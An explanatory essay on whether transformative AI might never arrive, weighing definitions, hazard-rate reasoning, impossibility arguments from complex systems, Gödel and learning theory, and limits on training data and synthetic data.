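# Could transformative AI never arrive? The arguments, their probability, and how to hedge

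## What "transformative" and "never" mean

Transformative artificial intelligence (AI) is AI that changes the world economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. No such AI exists yet. Researchers, companies and governments mostly argue about when it will come, but some sceptics doubt that it ever will. They point to limits in mathematics, in the supply of data, chips, electricity and money, in the pace of research, in robotics, in how economies absorb new technology, and in politics. Some of these limits might be permanent, while others would only delay transformative AI. Much of the confusion in the debate comes from treating the two alike.

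### How high the bar stands

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky was writing for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, and wanted a term that left open how such AI would work. AI could meet the definition in three ways. It could do everything human scientists do in developing another technology that transforms the world. It could perform, at about the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of all wages. Or a technology built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could drive the transition. AI might do one of these while lacking many human abilities, so transformative AI need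 not be artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can.

Readers tend to take "transformative" to mean something smaller than Karnofsky meant. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history. They changed much more after the Industrial Revolution than after the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or either world war. People who talk about a "fourth industrial revolution" usually mean a far smaller change.

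Economists often use a growth threshold instead. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) set it at more than 30% a year in gross world product, the combined output of all countries. At 30% the world economy doubles in under three years, compared with about 23 years at 3%, roughly its recent pace. In the data Davidson used, growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, so another tenfold increase would bring it to 30%. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) requires a year's output to exceed 130% of the highest level in any earlier year, so a quick rebound from a disaster does not count.

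The strictest of the common definitions is based on which tasks AI can do and at what cost. For an essay contest, Open Philanthropy defined AGI as AI that can quickly and affordably learn to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) take this to mean that the systems cost no more than $25 an hour, including robot bodies, and are already in use on a large scale. Self-driving vehicles that automated every driving job would not qualify, and neither would machines as intelligent as people that advised governments and wrote well-cited scientific papers, if they cost too much to run.

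"Never" is easier to defend under a more demanding definition of transformative AI, because more futures fail to meet it. If the definition requires AI to do nearly all tasks at human cost, a sceptic needs only one large class of work, perhaps nursing, that machines will never do as cheaply as people. That example does little to support "never" under Karnofsky's definition, because AI that did the work of scientists could transform the world even if people still did the nursing.

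The growth bar has a similar effect. Suppose AI raised world growth from 3% to 10% a year and held it there for fifty years. Output would multiply about 117 times, compared with about four times at 3%. Most historians would surely compare that with the Industrial Revolution, yet annual growth would never have come near 30%. RAND, the US research organisation, modelled the difference between AI that can completely replace human workers and AI that only assists them. Full replacement added 3.8 percentage points to yearly growth on average. Over fifty years, that would make an economy roughly six times as large as it would otherwise have been, with growth still far below the 30% bar.

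Sceptics and believers can therefore agree on a forecast but disagree about whether to call it transformative. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* defines transformative AI by its observed economic effect. The essay accepts that AI can be transformative "in the same way the internet was", though the internet would not meet the Industrial Revolution standard. It doubts that growth will accelerate greatly without ruling it out, which falls far short of proving "never".

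### How present systems improve

Several arguments for "never" concern how developers now build AI, so the reader needs four terms to follow them. *Compute* is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication.

*Pretraining* is the first stage of training, in which developers adjust a model's internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts a very large body of text and other data well. The pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. *Reinforcement learning* comes later. The model tries tasks, such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, and receives a reward for success, which makes the successful behaviour more likely. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of that year's International AI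 Safety Report, reports that improvements increasingly come from work after pretraining. A limit on pretraining alone may therefore leave much of the recent progress unaffected.

A *scaling law* is a formula, fitted to experiments, that relates a model's loss to its size, data and compute. A common form is

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the amount of training data; researchers estimate the other letters from experiments. As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink, but ever more slowly, so each further gain of the same size costs more compute than the one before. E is the part of the loss that remains however large the model and its data become. It reflects how unpredictable text is, and a floor under prediction error is not in itself a ceiling on what a model can do.

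Compute has kept pace with these rising costs. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond the human level, estimates that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute, spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three. Together these multiply "effective compute" by about 11 a year, which the report rounds down to 10.

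If AI capability stalled now, it would stay at the level reached by December 2026. By then AI had proved that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. It had moved a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. It had also found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel and drafted patches for them.

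### Not soon, not this way, not this century, not ever

"Transformative AI is not coming" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them often does little for the next.

"Never" may mean *not soon*. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give the strict version of AGI less than a 1% chance by 2043 but call it "rather likely by 2100". Government planners work with short horizons too. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the OECD, sets out separate scenarios in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* also includes a future in which progress slows. A stall until 2030 would matter to a minister, but it would be very weak evidence about AI in 2060.

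"Never" may mean *not with present methods*. Genewein and colleagues think the current approach may reach its natural limits by the end of the decade. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders compare the search for a technology to crossing a foggy forest where boulders block some of the paths. One open path is enough to get across, so proof that the forest is impassable has to cover every path, including those no one has yet imagined. Showing that language models cannot reach AGI would therefore be an important result about language models, but it would not rule out other methods.

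"Never" may mean *not this century*. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky gave a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100 for AI that can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. The remaining third includes both arrival after 2100 and no arrival at all. The difference between "not this century" and "never" is larger in Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, which used only the effort already spent on AI and the fact that AGI had not appeared by the end of 2020. Davidson's central estimate was a 20% chance of AGI by 2100, which leaves 80% for later or never, but he initially gave only 10% weight to AGI being impossible.

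*Not ever* is the strongest of the four claims, and the only one that no date can confirm.

### Ceilings and slowdowns

A ceiling is a permanent limit that no amount of time, money or ingenuity can overcome, such as one set by a law of physics. A slowdown delays progress or makes it more expensive but doesn't end it. For example, a shortage of power stations is a slowdown because people can build more of them.

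High cost would usually delay transformative AI rather than prevent it. Genewein and colleagues calculate that even if investment stopped growing as it has, better hardware and algorithms would cut the compute cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold annual reduction, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Those trends may also end, and a more capable system may need far more compute than today's. But anyone who argues that cost will rule out transformative AI forever has to explain why the price would stop falling while it is still too high.

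A long slowdown in AI progress can look exactly like a permanent ceiling while it is happening. Medical statisticians face the same problem when a patient's disease has not come back, because the patient may be cured or may relapse later. *No cure for cure models* (Putter and Andersen, 2026) simulated 5,000 cases in which the risk of an event rose and fell, coming close to zero at regular intervals. When observation stopped during the first lull, the share of cases without the event seemed to have settled at 55 to 60%. Standard tests indicated that the plateau was real and that the observation had lasted long enough. When observation continued until the next lull, the tests indicated the same about a new plateau at about 25%. Yet every case would eventually have had the event. A quiet decade in AI research would be weak evidence of a ceiling for the same reason.

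### The yearly chance

The difference can be defined exactly using the hazard rate, which is the chance that transformative AI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. The research organisation Epoch AI uses the same idea in its guide to Davidson's method, which treats each calendar year as one more trial at building AGI.

If the hazard rate is a constant 3%, the chance of getting through one year without transformative AI is 0.97, and the chance of getting through the 74 years from 2027 to 2100 is 0.97^74, or about 10%. The chance of arrival is therefore about 90% by 2100, and it rises to 99.99% over 300 years. Any constant yearly chance above zero, however small, makes arrival certain in the long run.

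If the rate instead starts at 3% a year and halves every decade, to 1.5%, then 0.75%, and so on, the yearly chances add up to 10 × 3% × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), or 60%. The probability that transformative AI never arrives is then about e^−0.6, or 55%. Nearly all of the chance of arrival falls before 2100.

A falling yearly chance of AGI leaves room for "never" only if it falls fast enough. In one version of Davidson's method, the chance was 1 in 300 in 1956, and each year without AGI lowers the estimate, to 1 in 301, then 1 in 302. The estimate approaches zero so slowly that the yearly chances still add up to infinity, which makes the probability of "never" zero.

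| Yearly chance from 2027 | Arrival by 2100 | Arrival eventually |
|---|---|---|
| 3% every year | about 90% | certain |
| 1 in 371, then 1 in 372, 1 in 373 … | about 17% | certain |
| 3%, halving every decade | about 45% | about 45% |

Anyone who argues for "never" therefore needs to explain why the yearly chance falls towards zero quickly enough for the sum over all years to stay finite. A ceiling would be sufficient, because the yearly chance would already be zero, but a fifty-year ban would not be enough if the rate returned to 3% when the ban ended.

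Transformative AI may also never arrive because some other event prevents it first. Putter and Andersen make this point about their patients, many of whom never relapse because they die of something else. Suppose, for illustration, that each year brings a 3% chance of transformative AI and a 0.1% chance that civilisation permanently loses the ability to build it. The loss then comes first in about 3% of futures (0.1 divided by 3.1). If a slowdown cuts the yearly chance of arrival to 0.3%, the loss comes first in 25%. So a slowdown can raise the probability of "never" without being a ceiling, because it leaves more time for such a loss to happen.

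A no-arrival world is a future in which transformative AI never comes, for whatever reason. There are four main kinds:

- **Capability stalls.** AI stops improving below the level that would transform the world, and no later method gets past the obstacle.
- **Capable AI leaves the economy much as it is.** Machines can do most intellectual work, but economic bottlenecks hold growth near its familiar rate.
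- **Humanity refuses to build it.** Governments or societies prohibit the necessary research, and the prohibition never lapses.
- **Civilisation loses the ability to build it.** War, pandemic or some other collapse destroys the necessary industry and knowledge, and no one ever restores them.

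## Whether general machine intelligence is impossible in principle

Philosophers, logicians and cognitive scientists have tried to prove that no machine can have general intelligence, starting from the mathematics of complex systems, Gödel's incompleteness theorem or the theory of computation. A sound proof would limit what AI can do, but it could still leave transformative AI possible. The arguments all concern AGI or a machine copy of the human mind, and transformative AI may need neither.

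### The argument from complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend the fullest version of the claim, which they first set out in a book of 2022, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They are strict materialists and do not appeal to a soul. Nor do they think that computers are too slow. In their view the thing that is missing, and always will be, is a mathematical model for the computer to run. Their argument has four steps:

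1. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
2. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social environment.
3. Nobody can model such a system well enough to reproduce its behaviour, and nobody ever will.
4. Therefore no program can reproduce human intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" in a special sense, contrasting complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour explicit equations can capture. A complex system keeps evolving, exchanges energy with its surroundings, reacts differently in different contexts and has no stable set of possible states. It is also non-ergodic, and the formal part of their argument depends on this property.

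A process is ergodic if watching one case for a very long time gives the same average as looking at very many cases at once. For example, one die rolled a million times and a million dice rolled once both average about 3.5. In a non-ergodic process, the two averages differ, and what happens to one case can depend on its own history.

Landgrebe and Smith borrow an illustration from Ole Peters, who studies ergodicity in economics. In each round of a gamble, a coin toss multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. These factors average 1.05, so the average wealth of a large crowd of players grows by 5% a round. But a typical player has about as many wins as losses, and one win and one loss multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a decline of about 5% a round. If everyone starts with $100 and plays 100 rounds, the expected wealth is about $13,000, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has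 52 cents left. Only about 14% of players come out ahead, and a few enormous fortunes pull up the average.

The same gap matters for machine learning because developers train a model on past data and hope it will work on future cases. Under the usual theory, this is guaranteed only if the past data and future cases come from the same fixed distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its surroundings never stay fixed, so low error in training and testing does not guarantee low error later.

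However, the gamble is a poor example of something that nobody can model, because a coin and two numbers describe it completely and school algebra gives both averages. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the gamble does not generalise to real complex systems, so they also need to claim that human situations lack the recurrent patterns a machine could learn from. They also move from "no guarantee of success" to "no success", but people who start a new job or move to a foreign country have no guarantee either, and most of them manage.

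### Two theorems, or nearly, on the other side

Defenders of AGI sometimes cite the universal approximation theorem, which states that a neural network with a single, large enough hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain as closely as one likes. If intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, some network can therefore represent it. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the theorem does not show that training would find that network. It also covers only fixed functions on bounded domains, while people live in an open and changing world. They are right that the theorem proves less than its admirers think. It removes lack of network capacity as a possible obstacle, but leaves open whether a network can learn intelligent behaviour.

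Another defence relies on the physicist David Deutsch's proposal that a universal computing machine could perfectly simulate any finite physical system, now known as the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. A brain is a finite physical system, so a computer could simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the principle is a conjecture, and that applying it to a brain would require the equations and starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, plus their environment. Nobody has these or could measure them. They add that even an exact simulation would reproduce only one course of events in one brain, and would not predict an open environment.

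That last reply requires more of a simulation than of a working scientist, who is also one brain following one course and cannot predict an open environment either. An exact running copy would do what the scientist does. The remaining difficulty is getting the data, and Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that simulation in principle is compatible with their thesis. So by "impossible" they mean that no one will ever obtain an adequate model. That is a forecast about what people can find out, and it is much harder to establish than a mathematical contradiction.

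### The case against benchmarks

Many people believe in AGI because of test scores rather than theorems, and Landgrebe and Smith have good evidence against relying on those scores. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real bugs in public software, and leading systems scored near 80% on it. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, after auditing 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently and finding material flaws in 59.4% of them. Models from several developers could also reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory, a strong sign that those solutions had been in their training data. On SWE-bench Pro, which includes private code, leading models scored about 23% at its release in 2025, though its tasks were also longer and harder.

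Other tests have similar faults. When researchers hid wrong answer options in multiple-choice tests, some commercial models could guess the missing options, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the questions before. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous answers, some companies privately tried many versions of a model and published only the best. Landgrebe and Smith see these faults as examples of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

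Some of the flawed tests in OpenAI's audit made the models look worse than they were by rejecting correct solutions. Landgrebe and Smith accept that bad benchmarks cannot prove AGI impossible, but they expect tests built from new, held-out material to show that machines cannot cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". A token is the small unit of text that a language model processes.

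### Whether a machine needs a model of the brain

The most detailed reply to the book is *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023) by William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works. His main complaint is that the book switches between two meanings of "cannot": that no one currently knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems, and that no such method could exist. The book's evidence supports the weaker meaning. For instance, it claims that complex systems do not fit "any known type of mathematical model", which does not rule out types yet to be discovered.

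Landgrebe and Smith need the stronger meaning, and they compare their result to the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. His proof assumes that such a program exists and derives a contradiction. Rapaport finds no comparable proof in Landgrebe and Smith's book. They cite the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg to rule out a future revolution in mathematics, but Rapaport points out that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus.

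Even if a complete model of the brain is out of reach, an engineer may not need one. Rapaport distinguishes emulation, which copies how a system works inside, from simulation, which only has to produce the same results. A machine with general intelligence would have to perform within the range of human ability, but it could do so without working the way a brain does. The book demands "the sort of reliability that can be provided by mathematical proof" from self-driving cars, but human drivers do not offer that, and a car that has fewer serious accidents than they do is useful even if it sometimes crashes.

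The book's best answer is that an approximate model of a complex system drifts away from reality exponentially, so small errors soon become large ones. This is a serious problem for long forecasts but a much smaller one for action, because anyone who acts can look again and correct course, as a cyclist does throughout a ride. Rapaport goes further and argues that all thinking relies on partial models, since a creature that tried to take in everything around it would be unable to act.

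Evolution also counts against the claim that creating intelligence requires a model of it. Natural selection produced human brains by keeping what worked, without a mathematical model of the brain. Developers do something roughly similar when they adjust a network's parameters until its output improves. Landgrebe and Smith can answer that the finished network is still a mathematical model, whereas evolution worked with living tissue. They would then have to show that living tissue does something no computation could approximate well enough. Non-ergodicity does not show this, because brains face the same changing world with an equally incomplete record of the past. The evolutionary argument does not address whether a mind needs a body.

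*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) defends a more modest position. It lists 23 candidate requirements for general intelligence, drawn from AI research, anthropology, law and economics, and argues that progress on one does not automatically bring progress on the others. If so, making models larger will not be enough to produce AGI, but other paths would remain open.

### Gödel's theorem

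A much older argument starts from logic. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system able to do a moderate amount of arithmetic is incomplete, meaning that there are true statements it cannot prove. He showed how to construct one for any such system S, which in effect reads "this statement cannot be proved in S". If S could prove it, S would prove something false. So if S is consistent, the statement is unprovable in S, and therefore true.

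Lucas (1961), in *Minds, machines and Gödel*, applied this to computers. A machine that produces truths of arithmetic works like a formal system, so there is a statement of this kind that it can never produce. Lucas argued that a human can see that the statement is true, so the human mind is not that machine. Engineers could add the statement to the machine's axioms, but the result would be a different machine with its own unprovable statement.

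The argument's weak point is that a person can see that the statement is true only if he knows that the system is consistent, and nobody knows this for a machine as complicated as a human mind. An inconsistent system can prove anything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* also describes the philosopher Paul Benacerraf's objection that the formal system behind a human mind might be so complex that no one could write down its Gödel statement. People could then be machines without being able to identify which machines they are.

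The physicist Roger Penrose offered a new version in 1994. If a formal system captured all his mathematical reasoning, he argued, he would know that the system was sound, because he knows that his reasoning is sound. He could then see the truth of a Gödel statement that the system cannot prove, which is a contradiction. He concluded that no formal system captures his reasoning. Critics such as the philosopher David Chalmers reject the premise that he knows his reasoning is sound. Mathematicians do make mistakes, such as the error in Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem, which no one found until 1890. Penrose replied that only "unassailable" truths count, but he did not explain how to recognise them clearly enough to satisfy his critics. Krajewski, a philosopher at the University of Warsaw, has since proved that every variant of the argument ends in a vicious circle, an inconsistency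 or the acceptance of something false.

Gödel himself concluded more cautiously that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable. Lucas later explained that he did not claim to show that minds are better than machines in general, only that a mind differs from any given machine in at least one respect. Such a difference would hardly affect how useful a machine is to an employer or an army.

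### A proof that learning is intractable

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept that thinking may be a form of computation, and that human-like AI is possible in principle. They argue that nobody can build it in practice by learning from data. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect records of what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, present or future. Her task is to find a program, within a given limit on length, that picks a human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance would. She need not even succeed every time. The theorem is that her task is still intractable, which means roughly that the resources needed grow so fast with the complexity of the situations that realistic cases become hopeless.

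The proof links Dr. Ingenia's task to a puzzle that Shuichi Hirahara proved intractable in 2022. A solver receives examples, each a string of ones and zeros labeled one or zero, and must decide whether some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, the solver could run it on the examples and test the resulting program on fresh ones. If that program beat chance, the short, efficient program would have to exist. A fast learning method would therefore solve the puzzle quickly, so there cannot be one.

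*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies the gap in the proof. The puzzle allows examples from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, but Dr. Ingenia's examples all come from human behaviour, which is highly structured. Human chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. The proof shows that no method can learn from every possible source, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s, but not that human behaviour is one of the sources from which learning is hopeless.

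Guerzhoy shows the mistake by applying the same proof to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, instead of human behaviour. The proof would imply that no machine can learn to classify the photographs, yet neural networks learned to do so more than a decade ago. It would even imply that no machine can learn to tell bright images from dark ones. Networks succeed with photographs partly because their design suits the structure of images, and a proof about human behaviour would have to rule out any design that suited human behaviour equally well.

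A weak way to repair the proof would be to argue that people can carry out any algorithm, including ones whose results no learner could predict. Someone who encrypts messages with a secret key does produce unlearnable behaviour, but failing to predict those messages without the key is hardly a failure of intelligence. Guerzhoy claims only that no one has proved human behaviour unlearnable, not that it is learnable.

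### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics is a good test of these arguments because a proof of an open problem cannot have been in the training data. On 4 December 2026 OpenAI published six papers in which an internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Michael Freedman had shown in 1982 that a four-dimensional space with the basic topological features of a sphere can always be matched to the standard sphere continuously, without tearing or gluing. The conjecture was that the match could also be made smooth, with no creases or corners. The model constructed "exotic" spheres for which this is impossible. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that the central result passed a check in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof.

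The four-dimensional Poincaré result was one of several such successes. The Chinese outlet 新智元, in *王炸！OpenAI官宣攻克四维庞加莱猜想，难度比肩黎曼猜想* (2026), compared the problem's difficulty to that of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians working with Anthropic's model Claude had proved the month before. The Navier–Stokes result came the same year.

The sceptical objection that the models only recombined what people already knew has some merit. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, explains that OpenAI's model gave two proofs, one of which follows a programme that Morrison helped to develop and uses "lasagna modules", a tool that Morrison invented with two colleagues. But human mathematicians also use tools that others made, so much of their best work would count as recombination by the same standard, and none of them had managed to finish this proof.

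The results contradict Landgrebe and Smith's prediction that machines would fail on material absent from their training. They could reply that their argument concerns complex systems, whereas mathematics is a logic system with fixed rules. But those rules determine only which proofs are valid, not which of countless constructions to try. Until recently, only human brains, which are complex systems by their definition, could make that choice well. A program has now reproduced one of the most admired products of human intelligence without a model of the brain.

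The results fit Gödel's theorem, since every consistent machine still has statements it cannot prove. They show that this limit did not put the problems mathematicians cared about most out of machines' reach. Penrose could still say that the machine does not understand its proof, but a machine can produce new mathematics without understanding in that sense.

Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem is about imitating people, so a machine that proves what no person could prove doesn't contradict it. But they also drew practical conclusions, among them that AI would remain "wrong in exponentially many situations" and that no one could tractably build human-level reasoning or problem-solving. Those conclusions look much weaker now, as does a related argument in *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024). The paper measures how hard it is to discover proofs by the complexity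 of a general problem, deciding which statements are provable. No algorithm can solve that problem for every statement, but mathematicians want proofs of particular statements, and machines can find many of those.

The mathematical results of 2026 refute the claim that machines cannot produce new mathematical insights. They are much weaker evidence about open-ended social settings, such as a long negotiation or a family quarrel. A proof stays valid whoever reads it, but people change their minds and behaviour in response to what a machine does, and no program can check whether the machine has judged them correctly. This is why Landgrebe and Smith have long centred their case on dialogue.

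Bakshi reviews mixed evidence on whether language models can infer what people believe and intend. In one study, GPT-4 matched or outperformed people on most tasks but was worse at recognising a faux pas. In another, models did substantially worse when researchers reworded the questions to mislead them. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its failures are weak evidence of what models can't do at the end of 2026, and even weaker evidence of what they can never do.

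If machines turned out to be permanently bad at such work, AI could still transform the world by doing the work of scientists. Even Landgrebe and Smith expect machines to change the economy. In a passage of their book that Rapaport quotes, they say the real challenge is "finding new occupations for those whose labour will be mechanised".

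## Whether training data runs out

Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, and the supply of it is limited. If progress depends on ever larger amounts, AI could stall when developers run out. Unlike the proofs of impossibility, this argument includes numbers and dates, so anyone can check it against what has happened since.

### How much text there is

The best-known estimate comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022; revised 2024). The paper estimates that Google's index holds about 250 billion web pages. The average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about four bytes, so the index holds roughly 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for uncertainty in each of these numbers gives a median of 510 trillion tokens and a 95% range of 130 to 2,100 trillion.

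The paper then adjusts the 510 trillion tokens for quality and repetition. Much of the web is junk, and earlier experiments suggested that developers can use only 10 to 40% of it without making their models worse. But a model can train on good text several times, which the paper estimates is worth having three to five times as much. The geometric means of these ranges, about 20% and 3.9, give 510 × 0.2 × 3.9, or about 400 trillion tokens, which matches the effective stock the paper projects for 2028. A figure of about 300 trillion from the same work is also widely quoted. Both figures include repetition, and the distinct text behind them comes to only about 100 trillion tokens.

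Meanwhile, training sets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year, and the largest held 10 to 15 trillion tokens. At that pace, a set of 15 trillion tokens would grow to 400 trillion in less than four years. Villalobos and colleagues combined this trend with a projection of how much compute developers would have, and concluded that models would use up the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028. This would happen about a year earlier if developers trained smaller models on extra text to make them cheaper to run.

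The first year of that window is almost over, and there is no sign of anyone training on hundreds of trillions of tokens. If the trend had continued, the largest training set would have reached about 86 trillion tokens in 2026. Alibaba reported about 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models in 2025. The leading American companies keep the size of their training sets secret, but their compute use gives a clue. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

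Villalobos and colleagues assume that training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token and works best with about 20 tokens per parameter. The ideal number of tokens for C FLOP is then √(20C/6), or about 18 trillion for 10²⁶ FLOP. Anthropic may well use several times that. But to train on 400 trillion tokens with 10²⁶ FLOP, it would have to limit the model to about 42 billion parameters, with nearly 10,000 tokens for each. At least one leading developer therefore seems to be making better models without following the trend that the forecast extended.

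### What more text would buy

In the scaling law L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ, where D is the number of training tokens, the last term is the part of a model's loss L due to limited data. It can therefore be used to estimate the effect of running out of text. The best-known values for the constants are from a 2022 study by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, usually called Chinchilla after the model they built. Two years later, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the study's data from its charts and found that the published values fitted that data poorly. Their corrected data term is about 2085/D^0.3658.

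This term is 0.032 with 15 trillion tokens and 0.011 with 300 trillion, so twenty times as much text would lower the loss by 0.021. For a model with a trillion parameters, the corrected fit predicts a total loss of about 1.88 at 15 trillion tokens, so the improvement is about 1%. An infinite supply of text would lower the loss by only another 0.011. These estimates depend heavily on the fit, since the original 2022 values would make the gain from 15 to 300 trillion tokens 0.048, more than twice as large.

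These numbers also extrapolate far beyond the formula's data, which came from models trained on at most about 500 billion tokens. And a 1% improvement in average loss could matter more than it sounds, because most tokens are easy to predict and the remaining gains may come from the hard ones, such as the next step in a proof. Still, if the formula is roughly right, adding more text of the same kind would have helped little, which weakens the claim that a shortage of text would be a disaster.

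### The case for a data wall

The argument that data will stop AI has three premises:

1. Progress in AI needs ever more human-written text.
2. The supply of such text is finite and grows much more slowly than its use.
3. Nothing can replace it.

Villalobos and colleagues give good reasons to accept that the supply of human text is limited. They estimate that the text on the indexed web grows by at most about 10% a year, far more slowly than training sets, which grow 2.4-fold a year. The main disagreement is whether developers can replace human text or do without more of it. A sceptic who argues that transformative AI will never arrive must also show that progress would stop before reaching it and would not restart.

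Some of the best recent support for the argument comes from *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a September 2026 study on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website. According to OODA Loop's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, the researchers took an open recipe for each year from 2019 to 2025, containing that year's publicly known improvements in model design and training, along with that year's open data. They found that, at a fairly small scale, more of the progress came from better data than from better recipes.

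This result is worrying if good data is about to run out. The study points out that nobody is producing another internet and that developers can improve a fixed collection only so far by selecting from it more carefully. If synthetic data helped little, the main source of progress in pretraining would stall. But the researchers did not test synthetic data and had no particular reason to expect it to fail. They also cite a remark by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that many past improvements in training data are of a kind that automated researchers could find simply by running experiments.

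### Reading the same text better

The easiest substitute for new text is to reuse old text. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that repeating text, or adding computer code to the mix, could make up for losing as much as three quarters of the text. But the model learns less from each further pass, and they estimated that repetition could be worth at most 3 to 15 times the original data. Villalobos and colleagues had already included some of this benefit in their estimate of the available text, so repetition cannot push back their projected dates very far.

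Changes to the training method can get more out of each pass over the data. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Konwoo Kim and colleagues limited themselves to 200 million tokens and tested how low the loss could go with no limit on compute. With ordinary training, the models soon began to memorise the text instead of learning from it. The researchers prevented this by penalising large parameters about 30 times more strongly than usual, then combined the predictions of several separately trained models. Together these changes matched the baseline's loss with 5.17 times less data, but required much more compute. Their fitted curves predict a similar saving with larger collections, but 200 million tokens is tiny, and nobody outside the big companies knows whether the saving holds for trillions. If it does, it is worth almost two years of growth in training sets at the old rate.

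Claims of greater efficiency often concern compute, not data. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the AI company Magic reports matching DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open model, with about 50 times fewer FLOP. That would make training far cheaper, but it doesn't by itself mean the model needed less text. The same is true of the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given result, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* attributes to better algorithms or better data. Epoch AI also warns that changing some statistical assumptions could move certain estimates by almost a factor of ten.

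Human learning is evidence that much greater data efficiency is possible. Someone who hears 20,000 words a day has heard about 150 million by the age of twenty. A training set of 15 trillion tokens contains about 12 trillion words, some 80,000 times as many. The comparison is unfair in some ways, because children also see, touch and try things out, and evolution gave them a brain suited to learning. But it makes it hard to argue that machines can never get closer to human efficiency and learn more from the existing stock of text.

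### Synthetic data and model collapse

Models can also write plenty of new training text. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. The question is whether a model can learn anything from text that another model wrote.

The main worry is *model collapse*. A model trained on an earlier model's output sees only a sample of what that model could produce, and rare things tend to drop out. Suppose a fact appears in one document in a thousand. A random sample of 1,000 documents will miss it about 37% of the time, and if the next model trains only on that sample, the fact is lost for good. Over many generations, the text becomes more uniform and less like what people write. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on its predecessor's output over several generations. By the ninth,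 the model responded to a prompt about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

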